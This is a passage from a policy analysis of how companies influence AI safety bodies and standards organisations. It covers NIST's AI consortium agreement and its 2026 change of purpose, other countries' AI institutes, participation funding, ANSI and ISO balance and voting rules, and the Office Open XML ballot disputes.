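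The board did listen to its public-interest members. After the first meeting, Mayorkas said the discussion had treated the effects of AI on civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. But DHS could easily have answered the critics by giving the 13 seats the notice left empty to people from outside industry, which would have cut the companies' share to 37% without removing anyone.

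The board had little time to change before the department abolished it in March 2025, under a new administration. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) records that the department also closed seven other advisory bodies and programmes. A secretary who can appoint and dismiss every member, and also close the board, can abandon a promise of balance at any time.

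### Industry groups around other institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has no standing consortium like NIST's and mostly deals with developers one at a time. It does work with companies on particular projects, such as the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that it launched in July 2025 for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the partners.

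In March 2025, Japan's institute set up a working group on safety evaluation in which companies play an unusually active part. According to Nishimura's *主催者挨拶* ("Host's Greeting"), a 2026 presentation from the institute, experts mainly from private companies run trials and write guides, while ministries and public research institutes are observers. Ubie, a health technology company, leads the subgroup on healthcare. Public bodies lead the other three, on robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consultancy, provides the secretariat.

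Neither this presentation nor AISI Japan's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the group's number of members. The total would be less informative than who holds the leadership roles. The group's stated goals include the "smooth introduction and widespread adoption of AI", so companies that sell AI for healthcare have a direct interest in what its healthcare guide recommends.

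South Korea chose a smaller group for its AI Safety Consortium, which began in November 2024 with 24 organisations from industry, universities and research institutes. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes the consortium's work as small, in-depth projects whose findings are meant to inform national and international rules. The institute itself started with eight staff on loan from a government research institute and planned to reach about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. With three member organisations per staff member, an institute can't check much of what its members give it. The ratio of public staff to members is therefore at least as informative as industry's share of the membership.

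Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, has two classes of member, Premier and General. Under its *Membership Charter*, each Premier Member appoints a representative to the governing committee, and only these representatives may vote. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. When the foundation started in 2023, it had seven Premier Members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, and more than 60 General Members. About a tenth of the members therefore held all the votes, which a count of the whole membership would not show.

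The government also keeps control through a state agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wholly owns the foundation and was one of its first seven Premier Members. Under the charter, members have none of the rights that Singapore law gives to members of a company. Even so, the committee guides which testing tools the foundation builds. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium, another of the first seven, says it is committed to building up independent test laboratories for AI. AI may well need such laboratories, but Aicadium would also gain customers if more companies had to use them.

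### What head counts leave out

Members contribute very different amounts of work. Suppose a task group consists of two companies that each send three engineers for one day a week and three non-profits that each send one person for two hours a month. The companies hold 40% of the seats, but in a four-week month their engineers work 192 hours and the non-profits' representatives work six, so the companies supply 97% of the labour. They will probably also write most of the text, because the people who work between meetings usually produce the drafts.

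The staff supporting each representative matter too. If a committee circulates a 90-page draft and allows a week for comments, a large developer's representative can ask a colleague to run an experiment overnight or a lawyer to check a definition, while a charity's representative may have to read it alone.

Outsiders can measure almost none of this for the NIST consortium. FedScoop notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. But NIST already holds some of the information needed, because each member's agreement must name everyone who contributes, even temporarily. The agency could publish the number of people from each member in each task group without identifying anyone. If it also published who led each group and who wrote the first draft, the public would learn far more than from another alphabetical list of organisations.

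### The cost of taking part

In a body without high fees, staff time is usually a member's largest expense. Using assumed round numbers, an engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year in salary and overheads costs it $40,000 for one day a week, and four trips at $2,000 each add $8,000. One active participant therefore costs $48,000 a year before any fee. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small consumer group might have to give up another campaign to pay for it.

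NIST also expects in-kind contributions, such as data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. A non-profit can offer expertise alone, but then it has less to bargain with than a company whose model the group wants to study.

Industry foundations also charge membership fees. At LF AI & Data, ordinary membership costs a company with 500 or more employees between $30,000 and $60,000 a year. AAIF's lowest paid tier costs $10,000, which would still be a serious expense for a small charity, and that excludes the cost of its representatives' time.

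Governments have tried several ways to pay for people who could not otherwise attend. European law allows the EU to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work, including ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation. ANEC still needed charitable money for its AI expert. The EU also pays individual experts through its StandICT.eu programme, which has offered about €3 million in a typical three-year round. But this programme supports European expertise in general, so it does not necessarily help public-interest groups catch up with companies.

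The United States once had a more targeted scheme. A 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission pay the costs of people who could not afford to take part in its rulemaking and whose interests would otherwise go unrepresented. The commission could spend up to $1 million a year, with no more than a quarter going to those the proposed rule would regulate. Critics complained that the commission funded groups that already agreed with it. Congress tightened the limits in 1980 and ended the scheme in 1994.

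California still has a related system for cases about electricity, gas and other utilities. The state's utilities commission orders utilities to pay the costs of consumer and community groups that have made a substantial contribution to a decision. This rewards useful work, but groups have to find the money first and may wait a long time to get it back, so the system suits established organisations better than new ones.

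A funding scheme for an AI consortium would cost little compared with what companies already spend. Supporting a dozen public-interest members at $48,000 each would cost $576,000 a year, slightly more than AAIF's list price for one Platinum and one Gold membership combined. The Federal Trade Commission's experience suggests that the agency running the consortium should not choose who gets the money. A separate panel could award grants for several years at a time, so a group would not risk its funding by objecting to a draft. The grants should pay for preparation as well as travel, because a member who can afford only to attend the meeting will arrive after others have written the text.

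## The membership agreement: who decides in the NIST consortium

Every member of the NIST AI Consortium signs the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which leaves the decisions to NIST. A grant could pay for a small charity to take part, but the charity would have no vote, just as Google has none.

Congress authorised cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in 1986, and NIST's notice founding the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), cites that law as part of its legal basis. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partners, so NIST would need a different legal authority to fund public-interest members.

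A CRADA usually has two parties, who can bargain over its terms. A consortium CRADA is closer to a standard form. NIST also uses such a form for its cybersecurity consortia, with blanks for the member's name and the consortium's title and purpose.

### The main terms

The agreement for the original consortium gives NIST final authority over decisions and working group membership (clauses 3.6 and 3.7). NIST also chooses who sits on steering committees. Even if every company in a group wanted to drop an expensive test from a guide, NIST could keep it in.

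How much NIST's authority helps depends on its staff. An official who can't tell whether a company is right to call a test unreliable will probably defer to the company, and the authority then makes little difference. It matters more on questions that need less inside knowledge, such as whether a guide should cover a particular danger.

NIST controls places in the working groups, so it can stop a dozen companies from filling one, but it can also leave out an awkward critic. It has even more discretion over sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice that renamed the consortium, NIST alone will decide who joins any research groups on national security, which will have extra security requirements. The group on chemical and biological security could become one of them. Some secrecy makes sense there, since a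 detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might also help that person. But fewer outsiders would be able to tell whether NIST had settled for a weak test.

Members of the original consortium owed a fee of $1,000 a year. About 280 members would bring in $280,000, perhaps enough to employ one or two federal scientists, so NIST didn't depend on the money. Every member owed the same amount, so a company couldn't buy a higher class of membership. PolicyRisk describes joining under the 2026 notice as free, so the fee may no longer apply.

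Clause 4.5 bars members from publishing results before NIST does and provides for a 30-day review. This prevents a company from publishing a flattering account of a joint test while other members are still checking the data. Read literally, however, the clause could permanently prevent members from publishing a result that NIST never publishes. This would hurt university members most, because academics need publications, while a company may be happy to keep a bad result unpublished.

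Clause 5.1 puts the results in the public domain, so a charity or a small company needs no licence to use a test that Google's engineers mostly developed. This makes it harder for a large member to turn joint work into a private advantage, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods to themselves. The clause settles who owns a result, but the public gains little if nobody releases it.

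NIST amends the agreement in the same way for every member, and a member that won't sign an amendment has to leave (clause 6.1). So OpenAI, for example, can't negotiate a private exemption. But NIST can also use the clause to change the whole consortium's purpose at once. NIST's July 2026 FAQ explains how members can get a misspelt name corrected in the latest amendment, but describes no way to negotiate the terms.

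A member may leave on 30 days' notice under clause 6.2. This gives the leading developers some leverage, because NIST wants their engineers and the developers have other ways to reach the government. Some have separate testing agreements with CAISI, and in October 2026 the White House launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out an accord with six leading developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). A consumer group that left, by contrast, might well lose its only regular contact with NIST's AI staff.

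### The first year and the pause

The consortium's members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then they had worked in five areas, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*:

- managing the risks of generative AI;
- synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound that AI produces;
- evaluations;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
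- the safety and security of models.

Members presented three pieces of work at the meeting. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage risks under NIST's Generative AI Profile. The second covered how to evaluate whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The group behind it had divided the problem into what a model can do, who might misuse it and how, and which test methods would detect the danger. The third covered safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that people use through a developer's service.

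These were progress reports. NIST described them in terms of "key findings", "key takeaways" and "next steps", and announced no finished guideline. Its announcement also didn't mention workforce skills or the supply of testing environments, which were among the nine tasks in the founding notice. That isn't a bad record for a ten-month-old body, but it gives outsiders little evidence of whether companies had weakened anything. FedScoop's complaint about missing records was slightly too harsh, because the announcement gives a rough idea of the consortium's goals and accomplishments, but it includes no minutes or drafts and doesn't mention any disagreements.

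Very little then happened in public for about a year and a half. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a "re-envisioned" consortium under future work in slides for one of its advisory committees. NIST's May notice (2026) described the consortium's research as "ongoing", but in July NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Any research that continued in between was probably on a small scale.

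NIST hasn't explained the pause. The most likely reason is the change of government in January 2025. The founding notice had presented the consortium as a way to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

### How the government changed the consortium's purpose

The redirection began more than a year before the May 2026 renaming. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. The new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills members might contribute, and it prioritised reducing "ideological bias". Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the president's directive against such bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. The founding notice had invited organisations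 to help develop "safe and trustworthy" systems, but by June 2025 NIST's web page referred to "effective and reliable" systems instead.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to convene the consortium, which the plan already called the "NIST AI Consortium", to build a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". NIST's March slides quote this instruction alongside others, including one to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The May 2026 notice cited the plan as a mandate for the consortium's new scope.

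These documents trace the change to the White House. They don't show whether AI companies had asked for it.

In March 2025, NIST's page on the consortium listed six aims. The current main page has almost the same list, but one aim has changed. NIST used to give priority to research that could lead to a better understanding of "AI's impacts on society and the US economy", and now gives it to research that will "promote the development and use of AI". A study showing that a popular product harms its users would easily have fitted the old aim, but under the new one a member would have to argue that the study would help adoption in the long run.

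NIST also shortened the list of expertise it wants from members. The 2023 notice listed 17 fields. Seven are missing from the version NIST updated in October 2026: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, how people and AI work together, and "socio-technical" methods, which study a system along with the people and institutions around it. NIST added one field, security vulnerabilities.

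The work itself changed less than these lists suggest. NIST set up six task groups, with the following remits:

- the zero draft on testing and evaluating AI systems;
- tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in ARIA, an existing NIST evaluation programme;
- gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI;
- the limitations of large language models in intelligence analysis, in partnership with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services;
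- templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests;
- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST restarted from the original consortium.

The table compares these groups with the earlier work.

| Earlier work or expertise | Position since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | Continues in the groups on the zero draft and on evaluation science |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Continues in the restarted group |
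| Generative AI risk management | No group of its own, though the ARIA group assesses risks and impacts |
| Red-teaming | No group of its own, though the IARPA group studies susceptibility to attack |
| Synthetic content | No group, though authenticating digital content is a possible topic |
| Model safety and security | No general group, though NIST still seeks expertise in security |
| Fairness | No group of its own, though the IARPA group's full name includes "Bias Effects" |

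NIST has therefore kept much of the work on measuring what models can do, including work on one of the most serious dangers. It has largely dropped work on how AI treats people, except where this overlaps with another purpose. For example, the IARPA group studies misinformation and flawed reasoning, but its goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. That is a good reason to study errors, but the errors that harm analysts will not be the same as those that harm people claiming benefits.

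PolicyRisk lists other areas in which the consortium may work, such as healthcare, energy, agriculture, policing and the monitoring of AI systems after release. Some of these could bring back questions about harm to the public, but NIST decides whether they do.

At least three of the six groups serve programmes that already existed outside the consortium. The slides show, for example, that NIST had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documentation, before it relaunched the consortium. NIST evidently set most of the agenda and then invited members to help. This limits companies' influence over the agenda, but public-interest members are just as unable to add a topic that NIST doesn't want.

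### Activity since August 2026

Apart from NIST's October updates to its membership pages, little public evidence shows what the task groups have done since the planned restart. NIST's testing center lists news up to the draft guide on measuring uplift, but doesn't identify any item as a consortium result. The groups may still be active. Other parts of NIST run several of the programmes they support, including ARIA, and a few months is a short time for technical work.

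Outsiders can't easily find out more. The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". NIST still makes this promise on its main page, but the current call for members leaves it out. NIST will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. A journalist who wants to know whether a task group has stopped working on a danger would have to ask a member, and the agreement now limits what members may say.

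### What members may say in public

According to NIST's FAQ, the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a single approved text. The text says that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, that NIST doesn't endorse products, and where to find the official notices. Members should make no further public statements, and NIST "will take appropriate action" if it learns that they have. They may repost information on social media only if it originally came from NIST, which would apparently rule out sharing FedScoop's article about the missing records.

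The 2023 agreement also supplied a standard sentence for members to use. But many organisations that joined in early 2024 issued press releases in which an executive or professor added their own comments on AI safety, and NIST seems to have tolerated this. The 2026 FAQ does not allow such additions.

The approved text also requires members to repeat the new purpose whenever they mention their membership, even if they are safety organisations that joined in 2024 for the original one. The founding notice said that the new measurement methods would promote "development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use". The approved text closely follows that sentence, but says that the methods will promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

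NIST has a good reason for some control over what members say. A company could use its membership to suggest that the government had approved its product, and NIST can't check the advertising of nearly 200 organisations. But a ban on implying endorsement would deal with that, and NIST's rule also covers criticism.

Members must clear opinion articles and other outside pieces with NIST. They send the draft to the consortium's staff, who arrange for NIST's public affairs office to review it. The FAQ doesn't give a deadline for the review or the grounds on which NIST may refuse clearance. The rule presumably applies only to pieces about the consortium, since it would be impractical for Microsoft to send NIST everything it publishes on AI. But NIST hasn't put this limit in writing, so a cautious university lawyer might tell a professor to clear any article on AI testing.

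Suppose a nonprofit believes that the zero draft on testing omits an important test because companies found it too expensive. It can argue its case inside the task group. If NIST disagrees, the nonprofit can submit an article criticising NIST to NIST itself, or wait until the draft is public and criticise the text without describing how the group wrote it. It can also resign, losing its place in the discussion, and speak 30 days later, although it may still have to keep members' confidential information secret.

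A rule against public criticism weakens small nonprofits much more than companies, even when it applies equally to every member. A large developer that dislikes a draft can lobby the Commerce Department or members of Congress in private. Public criticism is often the only pressure a small nonprofit can apply.

Clause 4.3 of the agreement protects whistleblowers, but it probably wouldn't help in this case. Such clauses in federal agreements normally protect people who report fraud, waste or lawbreaking to an inspector general or another investigator, and accepting a weak test against a member's advice is usually none of these. The First Amendment might offer more protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that it can protect a government contractor from losing a contract in retaliation for criticising officials. A consortium member could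 rely on that decision, but the outcome would be uncertain, and few charities would sue an agency they hoped to keep working with.

A better rule would let any member publish a signed objection to a finished document, as long as the objection contained no one else's confidential data. NIST would still decide what went into the document. Readers would learn which parts members disputed and could judge whether the objections had merit.

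### Whether the advisory committee law applies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act would address some of these problems. It covers a committee or similar group that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice or recommendations. The agency must keep the membership balanced, normally hold meetings in public, and take steps to prevent special interests and the official who appoints the members from improperly influencing the advice. It must also file a charter, announce meetings in advance, keep minutes, and let the public inspect the committee's papers. A federal official must attend each meeting.

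The law on CRADAs contains no general exemption from this act, so whether the act applies depends on what the consortium does. NIST can argue that members carry out research instead of giving advice. The rules under the act also exclude groups whose members give their individual views without trying to agree on joint advice, and groups that mainly do operational work. Most of the task groups probably fit one of these descriptions. For the zero draft, NIST could add that the text is ultimately for private standards bodies.

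The Federal Advisory Committee Act could still apply to some of the consortium's work. The founding notice gave the consortium the job of developing guidelines and best practices, which NIST could then publish as its own. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a federal appeals court said that a group is more likely to count as an advisory committee if it has an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. A steering committee that NIST picks and that agrees on recommendations about priorities would nearly fit that description. But the Supreme Court had already warned in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) against reading the act so broadly that it covers every group an agency consults. No court appears to have ruled on whether the act covers the NIST consortium. It probably doesn't cover the consortium as a whole, but it might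 cover a steering committee or a task group that votes on advice to NIST.

Even if the act applied, its requirement of balance would be hard to enforce. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates, and the judges couldn't agree on whether courts should decide such questions. A claim can still succeed in an extreme case. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the act, because all its members came from law enforcement and it hadn't followed the rules on openness. The NIST consortium includes universities and civil society groups, so a judge would probably accept it as balanced, whatever their share of the membership.

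The rules on openness would make more difference, as a small example shows. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises the agency on its programmes, is subject to the act. Most of its members come from industry, as the law requires, but anyone could read in NIST's March 2026 slides for the committee that the agency was planning a "re-envisioned" consortium, two months before it announced one. There is no comparable public record of the consortium's own meetings.

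Nothing prevents NIST from adopting similar practices voluntarily. It could publish agendas, attendance and short minutes for each task group, and close only the parts of meetings that deal with trade secrets or dangerous biology. The usual objection to open meetings is that companies might speak less freely in front of an audience. Minutes that record the arguments without the speakers' names would address much of that objection, but they would be less useful for finding out which company had argued for a change.

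### The cost of a government veto

Companies can't outvote NIST, obtain special terms or own the results. These protections are strong compared with those in other bodies that companies take part in. But they all work by giving power to NIST, whose director reports to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

This arrangement has a democratic justification, since voters elected the president but not the consortium's members. A later administration could use the same powers to bring back fairness and red-teaming without Microsoft's consent. If members could have blocked the 2026 changes, companies could also block a future government that wanted stricter safety work.

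Frequent changes of direction do the most damage to research that takes years. The members studying chemical and biological misuse presented their early findings in December 2024, and NIST planned to resume work in earnest 20 months later. Models became far more capable in the meantime. Interruptions also make recruiting harder. A university that lent a researcher to a group in 2024 has reason to hesitate before lending another if the next election may end the project.

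Congress could make the consortium's purpose more stable by writing it into law. It considered bills in 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis but didn't pass them. The wording would have to be specific, because a 2020 law already directs NIST to support standards that promote "trustworthy" AI, and NIST cited that law in the notice announcing the new scope. A duty to maintain and publish tests for biological misuse, with a yearly report to Congress, would be harder to reinterpret. It would also be harder to update if the main danger turned out to be something else, so Congress would do better to name a few lasting duties and leave the methods to NIST.

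NIST could also act without legislation. It could commit itself to publishing a proposed change of purpose, inviting comments and explaining its decision before it sends members an amendment. A new administration could abandon that commitment, but it would have to do so openly. Letting the members vote on a change would be worse, because companies and their associations would hold most of the votes.

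NIST could also change clause 4.5 so that members may publish a group's unfinished work if the agency closes the group or suspends it for more than, say, 90 days. Personal data, trade secrets and dangerous technical details would stay confidential. The government could still end a project, but a university or another country's institute could then continue the work.

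## Voting and balance rules in standards bodies

Standards bodies have no equivalent of NIST's final authority over its consortium, so the public has to rely on the rules about who may vote, how many seats each interest may hold and how large a majority a text needs to pass.

### The American rules on balance

Under a 1995 law, US federal agencies must use private consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. OMB (2016), the White House's Office of Management and Budget, explains how in Circular A-119. The circular lists five features that a standards body needs before its documents count as voluntary consensus standards:

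- openness, meaning that interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works;
- balance, meaning that a broad range of parties has a meaningful role and no single interest dominates the decisions;
- due process, which includes written procedures, notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts and access to other people's objections;
- an impartial appeals process for complaints about procedure;
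- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

The circular sets no numerical limit for balance, so a committee in which companies hold 70% of the seats could argue that it complies because the companies often disagree. The circular also does not bind standards bodies directly. Under it, agencies should consider how far a body met the five conditions, and whether fees or working methods kept out small businesses and public interest groups. An agency could therefore reject an AI testing standard written almost entirely by developers, but the circular leaves that decision to the agency.

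The circular also says that standards for measuring or testing ordinarily need less scrutiny if they are mainly empirical. An agency shouldn't give less scrutiny to a test of whether a hiring program is fair just because the test produces a number, since the result depends on the test's definition of fairness.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private organisation that accredits US standards bodies, sets numerical limits on each interest group's share of a voting committee in its Essential Requirements. Each body must sort committee members into interest categories, normally including producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on a committee for any other standard. A committee that doesn't meet these limits must look for members from the missing groups,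 unless ANSI has approved a different formula. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected person complains in writing.

These rules are stricter than the circular. While OMB was revising it, ANSI said that a body meeting the Essential Requirements would also satisfy OMB, according to the Essential Patent Blog.

Limits on each category's share of a committee depend on how the committee draws its categories. A July notice from ANSI (2026) about a standard for the energy performance of walls lists producers, specifiers, users and general interest as categories. Each additional category makes the one-third limit for safety committees easier to meet. In 2024, AI developers made up 8% of the NIST consortium and other companies 36%, so the other companies would have slightly exceeded that limit. If the organisers had given the ten banks, card networks and investment firms their own category,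 the remaining companies would have fallen to 32%, and the consortium would have met the limit with the same members.

The categories also assume that producers and users want different things. Producers and users of boilers usually do, but a company that adapts another firm's AI model and sells the result is both. Neither group necessarily represents the job applicants whom a hiring program rejects. Producers and users can together hold two-thirds of the seats on a safety committee, and because ANSI normally accepts a two-thirds vote as evidence of consensus, they could approve a standard that everyone else opposes.

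### How a company employee reaches an SC 42 text

ANSI's limits apply to American standards. In SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI, only countries vote. The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which this year combined the two organisations' procedures into a single set.

Take an engineer at an American AI company who wants its method of testing chatbots to become part of an international standard. The company joins INCITS/AI, the US committee that follows SC 42's work, and pays its fees. The US national body can then appoint the engineer as an expert in one of SC 42's working groups. Formally, experts act in a personal capacity and don't represent the country that appointed them, although their employers usually still pay their salaries. The text then goes through these stages:

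1. The US national body proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must offer experts. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline.
2. The working group develops the draft by consensus.
3. National bodies get at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft. The committee's chair then judges whether they have reached consensus.
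4. All national bodies, including those outside SC 42, may vote on an enquiry draft for 12 weeks.
5. If the draft then needs technical changes, they normally vote again for six weeks on a final version.

For a draft to pass each formal vote, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that have committed to vote and contribute) must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all countries may be against. Abstentions don't count.

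The engineer may therefore write the first draft, lead the project and then help decide how the United States votes on it. A multinational company can repeat much of this in several countries by sending local employees to each national committee. The Directives let a committee limit the number of experts from each country, but they set no limit per company.

The definition of consensus gives dissenters some protection by requiring the absence of sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". But the committee's leaders decide which interests are important. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, and may go ahead if they fail. An international non-profit can join as a liaison organisation, which lets it comment and sometimes appoint experts, but not vote. To join, it needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote on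 its application.

National bodies must give technical reasons for a negative vote, or the vote doesn't count. This stops a country from blocking a standard without explanation, but it suits engineering disputes better than disputes about values. A national body that considers a particular use of facial recognition unacceptable would have to find a technical fault in the text.

The Directives also tell national bodies to take account of all relevant interests in their countries, but they don't say how many seats companies may hold on a national committee or who should decide the country's vote. ANSI asks the US committees to avoid dominance by any single interest, but other countries have their own rules. The lack of a common rule mattered a great deal in ISO's most disputed vote on software.

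### The two votes on Office Open XML

Microsoft developed Office Open XML as the file format for its Office programs. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported, and some governments were starting to require open standards in their purchasing. An ISO standard would help Microsoft keep those governments as customers.

Microsoft first took its format to Ecma International, an industry association, which approved it in December 2006 with only IBM voting against. Ecma then submitted the text of about 6,000 pages to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology that is now SC 42's parent. Ecma used a "fast track" in which national bodies have one month to review a finished industry standard and five months to vote on it.

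| Measure | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes among participating members | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| No votes among all national bodies | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Yes votes among participating members, without the eleven newcomers | – | 8 of 22 (36%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |

Office Open XML missed both thresholds in the first ballot, according to the ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). It needed five more yes votes from participating members and had one no vote too many overall. It passed comfortably the next year (ISO, 2008). BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* reports that participating members voted 24 in favour and eight against, with nine abstentions.

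Eleven countries became participating members shortly before the first ballot on OOXML closed. eWeek's *Expert* lists them, including Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, and puts the previous number of participating members at 30. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, reported that nine of the eleven voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Edge found the timing suspicious but conceded that Microsoft's role in it was speculation.

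The surge raised the yes vote among participating members from 36% to 53%. It did not affect the other threshold, because those countries could have voted as observers. It also did not decide the second ballot, in 2008. Eight newcomers voted yes, two voted no and one abstained, but the format would have passed without any of them. Nine older participating members had switched to yes, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Norway.

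Some national bodies may have switched their votes because the text had improved. They had sent 3,500 comments raising just over 1,000 separate issues, and delegates spent five days on them at a meeting in Geneva in February 2008. But the technical review hardly seems thorough, since delegates had time to discuss only about a fifth of the proposed changes and settled the rest by voting on a form.

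In Norway, the technical committee grew from six or seven members to 30 during the dispute. Most of its members still wanted to vote no in 2008, but the management of the Norwegian standards body changed the vote to yes. Norway needed a rule requiring the management to follow its committee, or at least to publish its reasons for not doing so, because a limit on company seats would not have prevented the change.

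The American vote was also close. At one point the executive board of INCITS, the parent of today's AI committee, voted eight to seven for the format with one abstention, one short of the nine votes it needed, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Loses XML Vote*. The United States later voted yes with comments. When the board is this closely divided, a company could change the country's vote by winning over one more member.

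### The annulled vote in Sweden

The best-known irregularity was at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS), in its August 2007 vote on the OOXML document format. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that the number of voting members rose from nine to 34 in two weeks. According to Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden*, the campaign group FFII, which opposed the format, counted 23 new members, around 20 of them Microsoft partners. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that the partners had taken no part in the earlier discussions but paid the fee and voted. The format won by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions.

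Edge reports that Microsoft admitted an employee had offered "marketing assistance" to offset the $2,500 fee. A Microsoft manager said the company withdrew the offer once managers learned of it, and that the offer had not affected the result, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007).

SIS annulled its vote approving OOXML only because one participant had voted more than once. The rules allowed participants to pay to join at the last minute and vote immediately. SIS said it had no time to repeat the vote and would abstain, according to *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (The Register, 2007).

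The episode damaged ISO's reputation, but Sweden's vote would not have changed the international result. Sweden was not a participating member of JTC 1, so its vote counted only towards the second threshold. If it had voted yes, 18 of 70 votes (25.7%) would have been negative, which was still too many.

SIS later required members to take part in a committee's work before voting. That rule would have stopped most of the new arrivals from voting. ANSI's limits might not have, because a firm that installs Microsoft's software could register as a user. A balance rule needs to count companies together if one depends heavily on another for its business.

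### What ISO changed after the dispute

Many of the new countries soon lost interest. SC 34, the subcommittee on document formats, had also gained members during the dispute, and its rules required at least half of the participating members to respond to a ballot. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) looked at three later ballots on other subjects. Poland was the only new member that voted for or against anything, Colombia abstained twice, and the other new members didn't respond. *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, a blog post on the dispute, found that seven of the eleven countries that had upgraded their membership voted for Microsoft's format and then stayed out of a later ballot.

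Under the current ISO Directives, a participating member that fails to vote on certain drafts gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. It can return to participating status after a year. But a country may become a participating member at any time, even while a ballot is open. ISO could easily limit each vote to countries that were participating members on the day the ballot opened.

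Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the 2008 result. ISO and IEC refused to take the appeals further, and government technology agencies from six countries protested in *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration*. The heads of both organisations thought the process had followed the rules. They may well have been right, but an appeal about whether the rules were followed is little use to someone who objects to the rules themselves.

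EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* quotes an open letter from Geir Isene, the head of a software company, urging ISO to set and enforce rules on how national bodies decide their votes. ISO later published advice on involving stakeholders and building consensus, but national bodies still largely run their own committees. JTC 1 also wrote down principles for future meetings on ballot comments, mostly endorsing what had been done at the earlier Geneva meeting.

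Finished industry texts can still enter the process from outside, because the Directives let liaison organisations and "Recognized Submitters" propose them for adoption. The Linux Foundation's standards arm used a similar route for SPDX, a format for listing the components of software, which became an international standard in 2021. A foundation funded by AI companies could do the same with a specification for AI agents. This saves years if the text is sound, but national bodies see it only after its main design choices are settled.

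Microsoft's opponents had commercial interests too. IBM campaigned worldwide against Office Open XML, while the editor of OpenDocument praised the way Microsoft's format had developed. A UK court also rejected a challenge to the British vote. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that one company captured ISO, but much better evidence that ISO's voting thresholds can't make up for weak rules in national committees.

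### Two committees that harmed competitors

Balance and voting rules offer little protection if a committee's officers can act without a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that many states and cities have made law. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of these devices, lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a newcomer whose device cut off the fuel after a short delay.

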